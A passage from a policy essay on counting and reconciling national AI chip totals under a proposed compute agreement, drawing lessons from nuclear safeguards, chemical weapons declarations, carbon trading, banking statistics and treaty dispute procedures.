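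Comparing only the totals would miss much of this. If another 5,000 appeared only on Malaysia's list and a different 5,000 only on the American one, the totals would be 125,000 and 101,000. The gap would still be 24,000, and the explanation above would seem to account for all of it.

A percentage tolerance is also a poor idea. At this site, a 2% tolerance would ignore differences of up to 2,400 H100-equivalents, which is 150 times the draft's threshold for a cluster. Chips are separate, numbered objects, so there is no measurement error to allow for, though the secretariat might reasonably investigate large differences before small ones.

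Other mismatches need different evidence:

| What the comparison finds | Common innocent cause | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips only in the operator state's list | They are still in a warehouse | Delivery papers or a site visit |
| The same chips in different halls | Two plans of one building | A floor plan signed by host and operator, and by any guest state |
| Different operators or controllers | A sale since the last register | Company registers and the sale contract |
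| One serial number at two sites | A recent move | Transfer notice, then a test of the chip itself |
| A site that only one state declares | A late filing | The other state's answer, or proof that it has not joined |

To keep up with a 90-day cycle, the secretariat might send both states the differences between their declarations within ten days and give them another 30 to reply. That leaves about seven weeks for visits and corrections before the next register is due. Either state should be able to amend its declaration without penalty during this process, because states that expect punishment for honest errors will be slow to admit them.

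### When responsibility changes hands

The 20,000 new chips in Malaysia are in a gap between supplier and operator. Nuclear inspectors have dealt with the same kind of gap for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. It monitors over 700 declared facilities, according to Scher and colleagues.

Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement for states without nuclear weapons, a state reports each change in a facility's inventory, including shipments and receipts, within 30 days of the end of the month in which it happened. The report identifies each batch and gives the sender, recipient and date. The IAEA can then match shipments in one report with receipts in another and ask about any left unmatched. The receiver also measures what arrives, and the state must have a procedure for evaluating any difference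 between the receiver's figure and the shipper's.

The rules for international shipments also require the two states to agree on the point at which responsibility for the material passes from one to the other. The exporting state is responsible until the handover, which must happen no later than when the material reaches its destination. A country that the material only passes through is not responsible for it. So there is one responsible state at every moment, even if the paperwork is slow.

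A compute agreement could copy this almost directly. If chips travel from the United States through Singapore to Malaysia, the United States would be responsible for them until they reached the data centre, and Singapore would not have to list them. The operator's state would take over when the operator accepted the chips or when they first ran any workload, whichever came first. Under that rule, the United States would already be responsible for the 20,000 H200s in the example, because the operator had started its tests.

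For larger exports, the safeguards agreement normally requires notice at least two weeks before the state prepares the material for shipping. The draft AI agreement similarly requires at least 14 days' notice before any transfer of AI chips, whether domestic or international. Its technical body would have to approve each transfer, and both states would coordinate with it on the route, custody and receipt. The earlier version of the draft required only that inspectors have a chance to watch the transfer. Approval is a heavy demand for an agreement meant only to produce accurate totals, and notice would probably be enough.

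The IAEA's history also shows that matching declared items reveals little about undeclared ones. Avellar and Grunewald write that the agency's early reliance on inspecting facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The IAEA then began considering everything it knew about a state's nuclear capabilities. For AI, Baker and colleagues likewise treat checking that a state has no hidden data centres as separate from checking those it has declared.

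### Chemical imports and exports

The best figures on how often two honest-looking declarations disagree come from the Chemical Weapons Convention. It sorts dangerous chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains those with the least peaceful use, such as nerve agents, while Schedules 2 and 3 include chemicals that industry uses in larger amounts. States declare what they import and export each year, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) compares the importer's declaration with the exporter's.

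Declarations for 2023 listed 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals between member states. Of these, 807 were large enough that states had to declare them, and 567 of those (70%) showed discrepancies. The discrepancies involved 89 states. The OPCW says it follows up with the states concerned but gives no breakdown of the causes.

Many of the likely causes are mundane. A shipment can leave in December and arrive in January. A mixture can contain enough of a chemical to be reportable in one country but not in the other, or someone can record a transit country as the destination. Some companies don't know they have to report. In 2008 the convention's members agreed on a common definition of import and export, based on physical movement between countries and excluding transit. Fifteen years later most of the large transfers still didn't match, so a shared definition seems necessary but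 far from sufficient.

Schedule 1 has a much better record. For 2023, states declared 29 transfers. Both sides had notified and declared 28 of them, and only the receiving state had done so for the other. The obvious difference in procedure is that both states must notify OPCW at least 30 days before a Schedule 1 transfer, whereas states declare annual figures for the other schedules afterwards. Advance notice is only part of the explanation, because only 17 states took part and people are more careful with nerve agents than with industrial solvents. But it is the part that a compute agreement can copy.

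If an agreement covered 500 foreign-run sites and their declarations mismatched as often as those for chemical transfers, the secretariat would have about 350 cases in every 90-day round, or roughly 1,400 a year. Serial numbers should reduce that a lot, because comparing two chip lists identifies each chip that only one side declared, whereas a discrepancy in tonnes of a solvent doesn't identify which tonnes are missing. The early rounds would probably still be messy, and a treaty that treated each mismatch as a suspected violation would overwork its inspectors and offend most of its members.

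Experience with chemicals suggests that governments can resolve much of this among themselves. OPCW (2025) also describes a meeting at which 28 participants from 16 member states shared ways of finding and resolving discrepancies. The states included Germany, Switzerland and the United States, which needed to share methods even though they have well-staffed customs services.

Matching works only when two states declare the same transfer or cluster. Seven members of the Chemical Weapons Convention exported Schedule 3 chemicals to three states outside it, which had no duty to report receiving them. Similarly, if chips were shipped to a state outside the compute agreement, only the exporter would declare them. There is also no second declaration for clusters that a state runs on its own soil, which made up 2.9 million of the 3.3 million H100-equivalents in the invented three-state table.

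For domestic clusters, the second record has to come from the supply chain. The draft's Article VI would have inspectors follow each new chip from the factory until it is installed in a declared cluster. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because the supply chain is narrow and partly because many smaller sites may be able to train a model together. A chipmaker's sales list is a fairly independent check on a government's register, but covering chips sold before tracking began would require a long search through old invoices.

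### Checks on the chips themselves

Both states' lists can be wrong in the same way if someone tampers with the hardware. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, they showed inspectors non-working replicas with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers, in place of servers that had already gone to China. Reading stickers is therefore not enough. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment works, and suggest cryptographic attestation as a stronger check, in which a powered-on chip proves its identity with a secret key built in by its maker. The key is much harder to copy than a sticker.

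Inspectors can test a random sample of the declared chips instead of every one. If 2% of the declared chips are missing or fake, a random sample of 149 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.98^149 ≈ 0.95). The same sample size works for a hall of 10,000 chips or 100,000, provided the inspectors choose the serial numbers and the operator doesn't learn them in advance.

Avellar and Grunewald also propose asking owners to send randomly chosen chips at short notice, say 24 to 48 hours, to a nearby American embassy or trade office. A treaty could use its own regional offices instead. They argue this would be a small burden because data centres already replace about nine in every 2,000 such chips each year. That seems right for a few chips per site. But at the Malaysian site, which has 96,000 H100s, normal replacement would be about 430 chips a year, and returning a full sample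 of 149 would add about a third to that number.

Remote checks are especially valuable for enclaves, because the host may have no right to send anyone in. The most promising method is the response-time test that interested BIS, combined with attestation to prove that the right chip is answering. A reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 150 kilometres from the trusted server that sent the signal, or about 100 if the signal travels through glass fibre. Researchers have built a basic prototype for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own version. Avellar and Grunewald report estimated costs of under $1 million for the chip software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the servers.

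This method can distinguish a chip in Malaysia from one in China, but not chips in two halls of the same building. It would also have trouble distinguishing Singapore from the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor, where the data centres are only a few dozen kilometres away. Operators can slow a reply down to hide a chip's position, or use faster private lines to make a distant chip look closer. Anyone who takes over one of the trusted servers can fake the measurements, and Scher and Thiergart add that a thief who extracts a chip's secret key can make the chip appear to be somewhere else. The method also can't locate chips in crates, because they can't reply until they are installed and connected.

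No law requires any of this yet. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make the Commerce Department require location checks on advanced chips that leave the country. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. But if a treaty relied on checks that one member mandated and ran through its own companies, other members would have trouble trusting them. China would hardly accept Nvidia's servers as neutral, nor would the United States accept Huawei's, so members would need servers under joint control.

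Even perfect location data would fill in only part of an entry. A chip can prove its identity and rough location, but not which company runs it, who controls that company or which country's law applies in the room. To identify the controller, Avellar and Grunewald suggest software that searches company filings for concealed links between owners. It would help with shell companies in countries with public registers, but not much elsewhere.

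## Correcting national totals so that each chip counts once

Suppose Malaysia has listed a cluster that the agreement's rule assigns to the United States. Malaysia has to subtract the chips from its national total, and the United States has to add them to its own. The two changes have to happen together, because the chips count twice if only the United States makes its change and nowhere if only Malaysia does. Climate negotiators have already written rules for a similar pair of entries.

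### How states trade emission reductions

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each state sets its own target for greenhouse gas emissions, and Article 6.2 lets one state sell an emission reduction to another. In the first such transfer, in early 2024, Switzerland acquired about 1,900 tonnes of reductions from an electric bus programme in Bangkok. The buses had already lowered Thailand's measured emissions. If Switzerland subtracted the 1,900 tonnes from its own figure and Thailand left its figure unchanged, both countries would count the same cut. So Thailand has to add the tonnes back to its figure when Switzerland subtracts them. Negotiators call this a corresponding adjustment.

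Suppose a seller emits 100 million tonnes a year, a buyer emits 200 million, and the seller transfers credits for 5 million to the buyer. The seller reports 105 million and the buyer 195 million, which add up to the 300 million tonnes actually emitted. If only the buyer adjusts its total, the sum is 295 million, and if only the seller does, it is 305 million.

The seller's government first authorises the reduction for transfer. Canada (2023) describes this as the act that creates the tradable unit and obliges the state to make the adjustment. The state also needs a fixed event that triggers the adjustment. In a training exercise by the Alianza del Pacífico (2023), a Latin American trade bloc, an invented government makes the adjustment when it issues the units. Buyers in the exercise retire one batch in two parts, 75% in 2026 and the rest in 2028, so a government that waited for retirement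 would have to split its adjustment between those years. If a buyer and a seller used different triggers, their accounts would disagree for years even if both were honest.

States then report their adjustments. The *Guidance on cooperative approaches referred to in Article 6, paragraph 2*, issued under the UN's climate convention (UNFCCC), requires them to submit detailed information by 31 December of the year in which they file their two-yearly climate report. The convention's secretariat, which runs the system, checks the figures for consistency, and a team of experts reviews them. According to the UNFCCC's *Article 6 Technical Expert Review*, the team must recommend how to fix any inconsistent quantities that it or the secretariat finds.

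However, the reviewers can only make recommendations. States asked the secretariat to report cases where a state doesn't fix inconsistencies or doesn't respond (UNFCCC (2023)), which brings publicity but no penalty. States have since added a process for "identifying, notifying and correcting inconsistencies", which reviewers used for Palau (UNFCCC's *Report on the technical expert review under Article 6, paragraph 2*).

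Carbon Pulse's *Pitfalls in Article 6.2 reporting* (2026) says that UN teams had found inconsistencies in every review up to June 2026. These were reviews of initial reports, in which states mostly describe their arrangements for taking part, so they don't show that anyone has counted a tonne twice. Negotiators and observers were asking for reviews that allow more back-and-forth and are better at isolating the serious problems. From the start, a compute agreement should label serious problems, such as 20,000 missing H100-equivalents, differently from minor ones, such as a missing form.

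### Paired entries for clusters

The same method works for compute if every chip starts in its host state's total, since a chip's location is usually the easiest fact to establish. An entry then moves it to whichever state the agreement's rule selects. In the three-state example, where the rule follows the operator, the figures in thousands of H100-equivalents are:

| | On its soil | Moved out | Moved in | National total |
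|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 450 | 350 | 0 | 100 |
| A | 2,000 | 0 | 350 | 2,350 |
| B | 850 | 50 | 50 | 850 |
| Sum | 3,300 | 400 | 400 | 3,300 |

The two middle columns, "moved in" and "moved out", must have the same sum. If A leaves out its 350, the "moved in" total falls to 50 while the "moved out" total stays at 400, so the gap is obvious even if nobody knows the true world total.

B has to report both of its entries of 50 even though they cancel. If it reported only the net figure of zero, both columns would add up to 350, but nobody could match H's entry for the cluster that B runs there.

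Each entry needs the site's identifier, the chips' serial numbers, the two states involved, the date the entry takes effect and the test that decided the case. Both governments sign the entry, and the secretariat changes both national totals at the same time or changes neither.

This is easier than trading emission reductions in one respect, because countries are counting physical objects rather than estimating what would have happened otherwise. The Bangkok reduction is an estimate of how much more Thailand would have emitted without the electric buses, so Thailand and Switzerland could make matching entries for a cut that never happened.

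But emissions are counted afresh each year, so a sale changes national totals only for the years it covers. Installed compute carries over from one year to the next, so the entry that moves a cluster from Malaysia's total to the American one has to stay in force until somebody reverses it. If a needed reversal is forgotten, the cluster could stay in the wrong total for years. The secretariat should therefore ask both states to reconfirm every open entry with each new register.

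### Ship and aircraft fuel

Paired entries work only if some state will count the item in its own total, and climate negotiators have never agreed on which state should count the fuel that ships and aircraft burn on international trips.

A ship might belong to a Greek company, fly Panama's flag, refuel in Singapore and carry Chinese goods to Rotterdam. Counting ships' emissions where they buy fuel would give Singapore, the world's largest refuelling port, a very large total for a small country. Counting them by flag would assign much of world shipping's emissions to Panama and Liberia. Transport & Environment, a campaign group, reports that negotiators considered six ways to allocate the emissions as early as 1994, but each would have hurt states that could block it.

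In 1995 the climate convention's members asked ICAO and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's aviation and shipping bodies, to help allocate and control emissions from international aviation and shipping. According to the UNFCCC's *Emissions from fuels used for international aviation and maritime transport*, states calculate these emissions in their inventories but report them separately and leave them out of national totals. The limits that developed countries accepted under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol therefore did not cover them. Under the protocol, those countries were to work through ICAO and IMO instead. The convention's members also urged more work on bringing the emissions into national inventories (UNFCCC 2005), but the subject was still on the agenda in 2026.

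The omitted emissions are large. ICCT (2025), a transport research organisation, estimates that shipping emitted the equivalent of 911 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2023, about 1.7% of all human emissions, and that international voyages produced 86% of this. That is about 783 million tonnes, more than Germany emits in a year. International flights probably add over 500 million tonnes.

ICAO and IMO were awkward choices for limiting emissions from international flights and shipping. IMO's rules normally apply to every ship whatever its flag, whereas Kyoto limited only developed countries' emissions, and countries disagreed for years over which principle to follow. In 2016 ICAO adopted a scheme under which airlines buy credits to offset part of their international emissions. IMO's members set a goal of net-zero emissions by about 2050, but in October 2025 they postponed adopting a charge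 on ships' emissions. The European Union has its own charge, under which shipping companies pay for half of the emissions on voyages between its ports and the rest of the world.

The airline scheme also requires a country that sells a credit to an airline to add the reduction back to its own total, as Thailand did. No other country subtracts it, because the airline uses up the credit and international flights are not in any national total.

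### A line for unassigned clusters

Some chips will also not be accepted by any state, at least for a while. Two governments may still be arguing over who controls an operator, or chips may have left one site and not turned up at another, like the old A100s missing from the American list in the Malaysian example. The secretariat should publish these chips on a separate line next to the national totals, with their capacity, the reason they are there and the date they were added. It should also use this line for the other half of an entry when there is no state to assign it to. The national totals and this line then add up to all declared capacity.

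The transport figures are a fair argument for such a line, because states have to calculate them, which lets researchers estimate how much is missing. But states have also left the emissions on that line for over thirty years. Emissions there count against no state's target, so few states have had much reason to move them.

Every item on the line needs an expiry date, because otherwise a state close to its ceiling would benefit from prolonging a dispute. After, say, 180 days, an operating cluster would count toward its host state's total, which is also where the ordered tests end. Lost chips have no known host, so they should count toward the total of the state that last declared them until it can explain where they went.

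### Bank loans by place and by nationality

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) is a Basel institution owned by central banks, unrelated to the American export office with the same initials. It compiles international banking statistics in two ways. The locational statistics count what bank offices in each country have lent and borrowed, whoever owns the offices. They showed $47.6 trillion of cross-border claims at the end of March 2026 (BIS (2026)). The consolidated statistics count each banking group's worldwide business under the country of its controlling parent.

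BIS (2024) gives the example of a German bank that lends to a borrower in Brazil through its London office. The locational statistics count the loan among those made by banks in the United Kingdom. The consolidated statistics count it among German banks' claims on Brazil and leave out the London office.

The difference affects the total when money passes through several offices. Suppose the bank's head office in Frankfurt lends $100 million to its London subsidiary, which lends it to a company in São Paulo. The locational statistics include a German claim on the United Kingdom and a British claim on Brazil, which add up to $200 million, although Brazil has received only $100 million.

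For the consolidated statistics, the bank first combines the balance sheets of all its offices. The internal loan is an asset in Frankfurt and a debt in London, so it cancels out, leaving the $100 million claim on Brazil. BIS (2019) requires banking groups to eliminate positions between their own entities. Eliminating them has a large effect, because banks' offshore affiliates account for over 40% of cross-border bank lending (BIS (2026)).

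Central banks began asking for combined figures in the 1970s, when banks moved business to Caribbean centres and little was known about it. BIS (2024) notes that financial centres such as Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands shrink or "disappear" in counts by nationality. Likewise, H's total falls from 450 thousand H100-equivalents to 100 thousand when chips are counted by operator instead of location.

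Counting by nationality also needs fewer participants. In 2016, 47 countries reported to the BIS by location, but only 31 reported consolidated figures, which cover their banks' offices worldwide. For compute, a few headquarters states would cover most foreign-run clusters, but a few refusals would also leave larger gaps in the count. The BIS has received no data from Russian authorities since February 2022 (BIS's *Reporting countries*).

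### A bank on neither list

Depfa Bank was incorporated in Ireland, but from 2007 to 2014 it belonged to Hypo Real Estate, a German property finance company. Ireland left Depfa off its list of domestic banks because its parent was German, and Germany left out Hypo Real Estate because it wasn't itself a bank. Depfa was therefore on neither list, even though both authorities followed the rules. In October 2008, Depfa's funding problems forced a rescue of Hypo Real Estate worth about €50 billion.

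The BIS has a special category for such banks, in which the host country reports the whole group. To avoid counting a bank twice, it brings the home and host authorities together to decide who the controlling parent is and who will submit the data.

BIS (2013) also describes a yearly check. Each host sends the BIS a list of the bank offices on its territory and the nationality of each office's parent. The BIS merges the lists, sends each home authority a list of its banks' foreign offices to verify, and then looks for banks that appear twice or not at all. Banks with no single parent are classed as "consortium banks". The secretariat of a compute agreement could run the same check on data centre operators before it looked at any chips, which would catch a company like Depfa.

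This is possible for banks because their supervisors already require them to produce combined accounts for the whole group. Where no such supervisor exists, the data are much poorer. The BIS says that nobody has comprehensive figures by nationality for investment funds and similar firms. Cloud companies are more like the funds than the banks in this respect, so the agreement itself would have to require them to produce combined figures.

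### Two series for compute

For chips, the equivalent of an internal loan is an internal lease. Suppose an American cloud group buys 10,000 H100s through a leasing subsidiary in Ireland, which leases them to a subsidiary in Malaysia, which reserves them for the group's research lab in California. One company owns the chips, one runs them and one uses them, so each might declare 10,000. If governments added up the three declarations, they would count 30,000. A consolidated declaration by the parent leaves out the two internal contracts and lists 10,000 chips in Malaysia under American control.

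Consolidation doesn't remove the duplicate if the group rents the same chips to an independent AI company, because the two firms don't share a balance sheet. Both can reasonably say that they have 10,000 chips, so the agreement's test for long reservations has to determine which firm counts them.

The secretariat could then publish one series by host state and one by the state responsible under the counting rule. An agreement with separate ceilings for place and operator would need both. The BIS also groups the bank offices in each country by the nationality of their parent. The equivalent for compute, a full table of chips by host state and operator nationality, would be the most informative version but the hardest to publish, because a cell containing only one company would reveal that company's chip count. Small cells could be merged, as the BIS does when it groups some countries into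 residual lines to protect confidentiality.

No bank has to stop lending because its country's total in the BIS statistics is too high. Under compute ceilings, however, a classification error could be worth billions of dollars to somebody, so the secretariat should expect more such errors than in the banking figures.

### A sale in August

On 15 August, a company from A sells a site in H with 40 thousand H100-equivalents to a company from B. No chips move, so H's territorial total stays at 450. A's national total should fall from 2,350 to 2,310, and B's should rise from 850 to 890. The totals in the next register, which gives the position on 30 September, depend on who has recorded the sale by then.

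| National totals on 30 September | H | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both post | 100 | 2,310 | 890 | 3,300 |
| Only A posts | 100 | 2,310 | 850 | 3,260 |
| Only B posts | 100 | 2,350 | 890 | 3,340 |
| Neither posts | 100 | 2,350 | 850 | 3,300 |

Suppose A's ceiling is 2,350 and B's is 880. A is exactly at its limit, and the sale gives it room for 40 thousand more chips, so A's government will report the sale immediately. The sale puts B 10 thousand over its limit, so B's government has a reason to delay reporting it. The most likely mistake is therefore the one in the second row, where neither country counts the chips.

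The undercount can also go unnoticed. If A uses the new room to install another 40 thousand chips at home, its total returns to 2,350 and the declared sum returns to 3,300, the same as before the sale. The true figure is now 3,340, but anyone watching only the declared sum would conclude that nothing had happened.

The paired-entry rule prevents this because A's deduction has no effect until B has signed for the same chips. Until then, A's total stays at 2,350 and A can't build. That is a little unfair to A, which no longer controls the site, but A's company can protect itself by making B's signature a condition of the sale. H can help confirm the change of operator, since its consent named the old operator and the new one needs a new notice. If B denies that the buyer is its company, the site goes on the unassigned line until somebody settles the question.

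If B doesn't sign until December, the entry should still take effect from 15 August, and the secretariat should reissue the September figures with A at 2,310 and B at 890, keeping the old version available. Otherwise, by signing late, B would have four months at a total it wasn't entitled to. Ceilings should apply to the figure on each register date, not to a yearly average. An average would assign 24.8 thousand of the 40 thousand to A and 15.2 thousand to B, and neither figure would match the actual count on any day of the year.

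The sale also distorts growth rates. B's total rises by 4.7% without anyone in B buying a new chip. The BIS treats a bank's change of nationality as a break in the series and asks for the values before and after it, so that analysts can separate reclassified loans from new ones. A compute register could do the same by marking the 40 thousand as a transfer.

The buyer may also find fewer chips than it paid for. If A's company lists 40,000 H100-equivalents and B's company can find only 38,000 when it takes over, the entry should move only the chips whose serial numbers are on both lists. The other 2,000 stay in A's total until A's company works out where they are.

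## Settling a contested cluster

Two governments can apply the same ordered tests and still reach different answers. Suppose a site in H has 40 thousand H100-equivalents and its operator has two shareholders. A company from B owns 51% of the shares but has signed a contract to vote as the other shareholder, a company from A, tells it to. The agreement counts a cluster against the state of whoever holds a majority of the operator's votes. A's government says B's company holds the majority because it owns the shares, while B's government says A's company does because it decides how those shares vote. Both readings are defensible, and neither government wants the cluster counted toward its ceiling.

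Older agreements have had to settle similar disputes. The table includes New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia that limited long-range nuclear weapons, and tax treaties, which determine where a company with ties to two countries is resident.

| Procedure | Who can raise a dispute | Deadlines | Who decides | Does the result bind? | Rule for the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
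| Joint Consultative Group (European tank treaty) | Any member | A session opens within 15 days and lasts up to four weeks | All members, by consensus | Only if nobody objects | None |
| Bilateral Consultative Commission (New START) | Either party | At least two meetings a year | Both parties | Only if both agree | Weapons count until their owner converts or eliminates them by the agreed procedure |
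| Clarification request (Chemical Weapons Convention) | Any member | 10 days to answer | Nobody, though the Executive Council can help | No | None |
| Mutual agreement (tax treaties) | Usually the company | None | The two tax authorities | Yes, once they agree | The company gets no treaty relief unless the authorities allow it |
| Arbitration (some tax treaties) | The company | Usually available after two years | Independent arbitrators | Yes, unless the company rejects the outcome | The same as for mutual agreement |
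| Article XI (draft AI agreement) | Any party | 36 hours to acknowledge, 5 days to answer, none for the decision | The Executive Council | Yes | None |

### Commissions that work by agreement

The tank treaty's Joint Consultative Group was responsible for resolving ambiguities and looking into disputes, according to OSCE's *Joint Consultative Group*. Under the *Protocol on the Joint Consultative Group*, any member could call a session beyond the two regular ones each year, members took turns as chair, and the proceedings were confidential. Confidentiality would suit a compute agreement well, because a government could admit a mistake about a cloud company's chips without telling the company's competitors.

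One of the group's first disputes was about which weapons counted. The Soviet Union had transferred army divisions to its navy's coastal defences and argued that the treaty did not cover their equipment or that of its marines. The dispute involved 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces. The other 21 members disagreed, and in June 1991 Moscow promised to cut the same numbers from its other forces. The group gave the two sides a place to talk, but the pressure came mainly from Western governments, which delayed ratification until Moscow gave way. Governments negotiating a compute agreement could apply that pressure only before the agreement came into force.

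Russia kept attending the group for more than seven years after suspending the treaty, then left in March 2015, according to NTI. After that, the group could still meet but could not settle anything that needed Russia's consent.

New START's commission, which was to meet in Geneva at least twice a year (NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*), was useful for routine business. In February 2013, for example, the delegations signed a decision on the number of missile launches for which they would exchange flight data (*Fifth Session of the Bilateral Consultative Commission Under the New START Treaty*, 2013). But the two countries could use the commission to change only the treaty's protocol, not their substantive rights or obligations, according to a fact sheet from the US Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation (*Bilateral Consultative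 Commission (BCC)*, 2010). A commission with the same limits could clarify what it means to "hold" a majority of votes, but it could hardly make A or B accept the site.

These limits mattered in a dispute over 56 submarine missile launchers and 41 bombers. The United States said in February 2018 that it had converted them so that they could no longer carry nuclear weapons. It left them out of its total, which came to 800, the treaty's limit. Russia said that it could not confirm the conversions and went on counting them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019), missiles, bombers and warheads counted until their owner had converted or eliminated them as the protocol required. But nobody had the power to decide whether a conversion met that standard, so each government kept its own count.

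Stricter deadlines would probably not have helped. Under the original START treaty of 1991, a government had 14 days to answer a request for a meeting and had to list the questions it meant to raise (State Department's *JCIC Protocol*). That rule is sensible, but it works only if both governments want to meet. Russia postponed a session of the New START commission planned for November 2022 and suspended the treaty three months later.

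New START expired on 5 February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that there was no informal understanding, and that Washington would accept new limits only if China joined. In late September the Kremlin was still saying that talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). The argument over the 56 launchers and 41 bombers is now unlikely to be settled.

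### Ten days to answer

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that doubts another's compliance can ask it directly for an explanation, and the other must answer within ten days. If the answer is inadequate, the first member can ask the convention's Executive Council to get a better one. If the matter is still unresolved after 60 days, that member can request a special session of all the members.

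In October 2021, 45 members used this procedure to ask Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Russia replied within the ten-day deadline, mostly with questions of its own, and the two sides came no closer to agreement.

Contested clusters should usually be easier to settle. One of the two governments may not know about the contract between the shareholders, and seeing it could end the dispute. A compute agreement should require each government to attach the documents it relies on, because a denial without them does little to settle the matter.

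Baker and colleagues list what inspectors could do when evidence about compliance is inconclusive. They could ask for clarification, investigate the suspicious site more closely, and then use more intrusive checks than the agreement normally allows. In extreme cases they could demand that a state switch off some or all of its clusters. Baker and colleagues also suggest imposing part of a penalty, so that a state can't commit a serious violation through a series of ambiguous ones.

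Most of these steps are meant for suspected cheating, but A and B agree that the chips exist and where they are. Their dispute is about whose cluster it is. Baker and colleagues point out that checking a cap on the ownership of compute requires no evidence of what the chips are doing, so share registers and contracts should be enough to settle the dispute. This helps with enclaves, where the host's officials may not be able to go in.

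Switching off the site would also be expensive. At $2 an hour for an H100, the price Baker and colleagues use in one calculation, 40,000 H100-equivalents bring in about $1.9 million a day. The operator would lose that revenue because of an administrative dispute between two governments.

### Companies resident in two countries

Tax authorities face nearly the same question as A and B. If a company has its legal seat in one country and its managers in another, both countries may treat it as resident and tax its worldwide income. Most tax treaties draw on a model published by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Until 2017 the model assigned such a company to the country of its "effective management". Companies could influence this by choosing where to hold board meetings, so under the current model the two tax authorities try to agree on each case, based on where the company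 has its managers, its legal seat and any other relevant ties.

If they don't agree, the company gets only the relief under the treaty that they choose to allow. Delay therefore hurts the company, which can do little except send documents and wait.

OECD figures on this mutual agreement procedure cover all tax disputes, not only those over residence. In 2022 the average case took about 29 months if it concerned prices charged between related companies, and about 22 months otherwise. About three quarters of cases ended in a full solution and about 2% in no agreement. In most of the others, one country gave relief on its own, the taxpayer withdrew or the authorities rejected the claim. This is a good record for a procedure that only obliges the two sides to try to reach agreement. But if a dispute over a cluster took 22 months, the totals would be wrong throughout, and world compute would multiply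 about ninefold in that time at a growth rate of 3.3-fold a year.

Some treaties add arbitration. Under the OECD model, a company whose case is still open after two years can send the unresolved issues to arbitrators, and their decision binds both governments unless the company rejects it. In the version that Canada and the United States use, the arbitrators must choose one government's proposal without changing it. Few cases get that far, and arbitration probably matters mainly because officials would rather settle than let outsiders choose.

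Governments are reluctant to let others decide residence, though. The tax treaty between Canada and the United States lets arbitrators decide where an individual is resident, but not where a company is. If two close allies kept that decision for themselves, the United States and China are unlikely to be more willing to let a panel assign clusters worth billions of dollars.

An international court is even slower. The Chemical Weapons Convention encourages members to take suitable disputes to the International Court of Justice. In the *Barcelona Traction* case, which depended on a company's nationality, more than seven years passed between Belgium's final application and the judgment.

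### Article XI of the draft AI agreement

The draft by Scher and colleagues is based partly on the Chemical Weapons Convention but sets shorter deadlines. A state that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. Scher and colleagues chose five days instead of ten because digital developments spread quickly, and they think even five may be too many. They want a ruling before any state turns to the sabotage or military strikes that Article XII allows as a last resort.

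That makes sense for a suspected training run, but less for the site in H, because B's government may need more than five days to get a contract from a company, and a two-week wait would do little harm.

If the answer doesn't resolve the matter, the complaining state can take it to the Executive Council, which has no deadline. The Council can have the agreement's technical body collect documents, hold closed sessions and recommend a solution, which is roughly what settling a contested cluster requires. Its stronger powers, which range from extra monitoring to the surrender of hardware and calls for sanctions, require a finding that a state has violated the agreement, and a government that sincerely believes a cluster is its neighbour's hasn't done so.

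The Council would at first have two members, the United States and China, and it could act only if both agreed. If the United States and Saudi Arabia disagreed about the American-run hall of 13,155 H100-equivalents, the United States could block any decision about it. The earlier version on If Anyone Builds It has a Council of 15 that decides by majority, so no single state could block a decision, but it has no rule against a state voting on its own case. Neither version specifies which state the cluster counts against until the Council decides. That may matter more than the decision itself, because it determines whether any state has a reason to seek one.

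### What counts in the meantime

Suppose that, without the contested site, A has 2,350 thousand H100-equivalents under a national ceiling of 2,400 thousand, B has 850 thousand under a ceiling of 900 thousand, and H has 100 thousand under a ceiling of 150 thousand. Each has room for another 50 thousand. The table shows how much room they have, in thousands, once the site's 40 thousand are counted.

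| Whom the site counts against | A's room | B's room | H's room | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| Both A and B | 10 | 10 | 50 | 70 |
| The host, H | 50 | 50 | 10 | 110 |
| A alone, after a settlement | 10 | 50 | 50 | 110 |
| B alone, after a settlement | 50 | 10 | 50 | 110 |

If the site counts against neither A nor B, both have a reason to keep arguing, since a settlement would cut one side's room under its ceiling by 40 and give the other nothing. At $2 an hour, the chips that fit in that room would bring in about $350 million over 180 days, before costs. The dispute also gets harder to settle as it goes on, because once both sides have filled their room with new chips, the loser will be 40 over its ceiling when it concedes and will have to switch chips off.

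If the site counts against both states, they have a much better incentive to settle. A settlement gives 40 back to one and takes nothing more from the other. When both are short of room under their limits, they can probably reach a deal.

The trouble starts when only one side is short of room. Suppose A's ceiling is 3,000, leaving room for 610 even with the site included. B has room for 10, and one of its companies wants to install 40 at home. Conceding wouldn't help B, because the site would then count against it permanently. B needs A's signature, and A loses nothing however long it waits. Each day of delay costs B's company up to $1.9 million in lost rental income, so A could demand a lot in return for signing, perhaps on an issue unrelated to compute.

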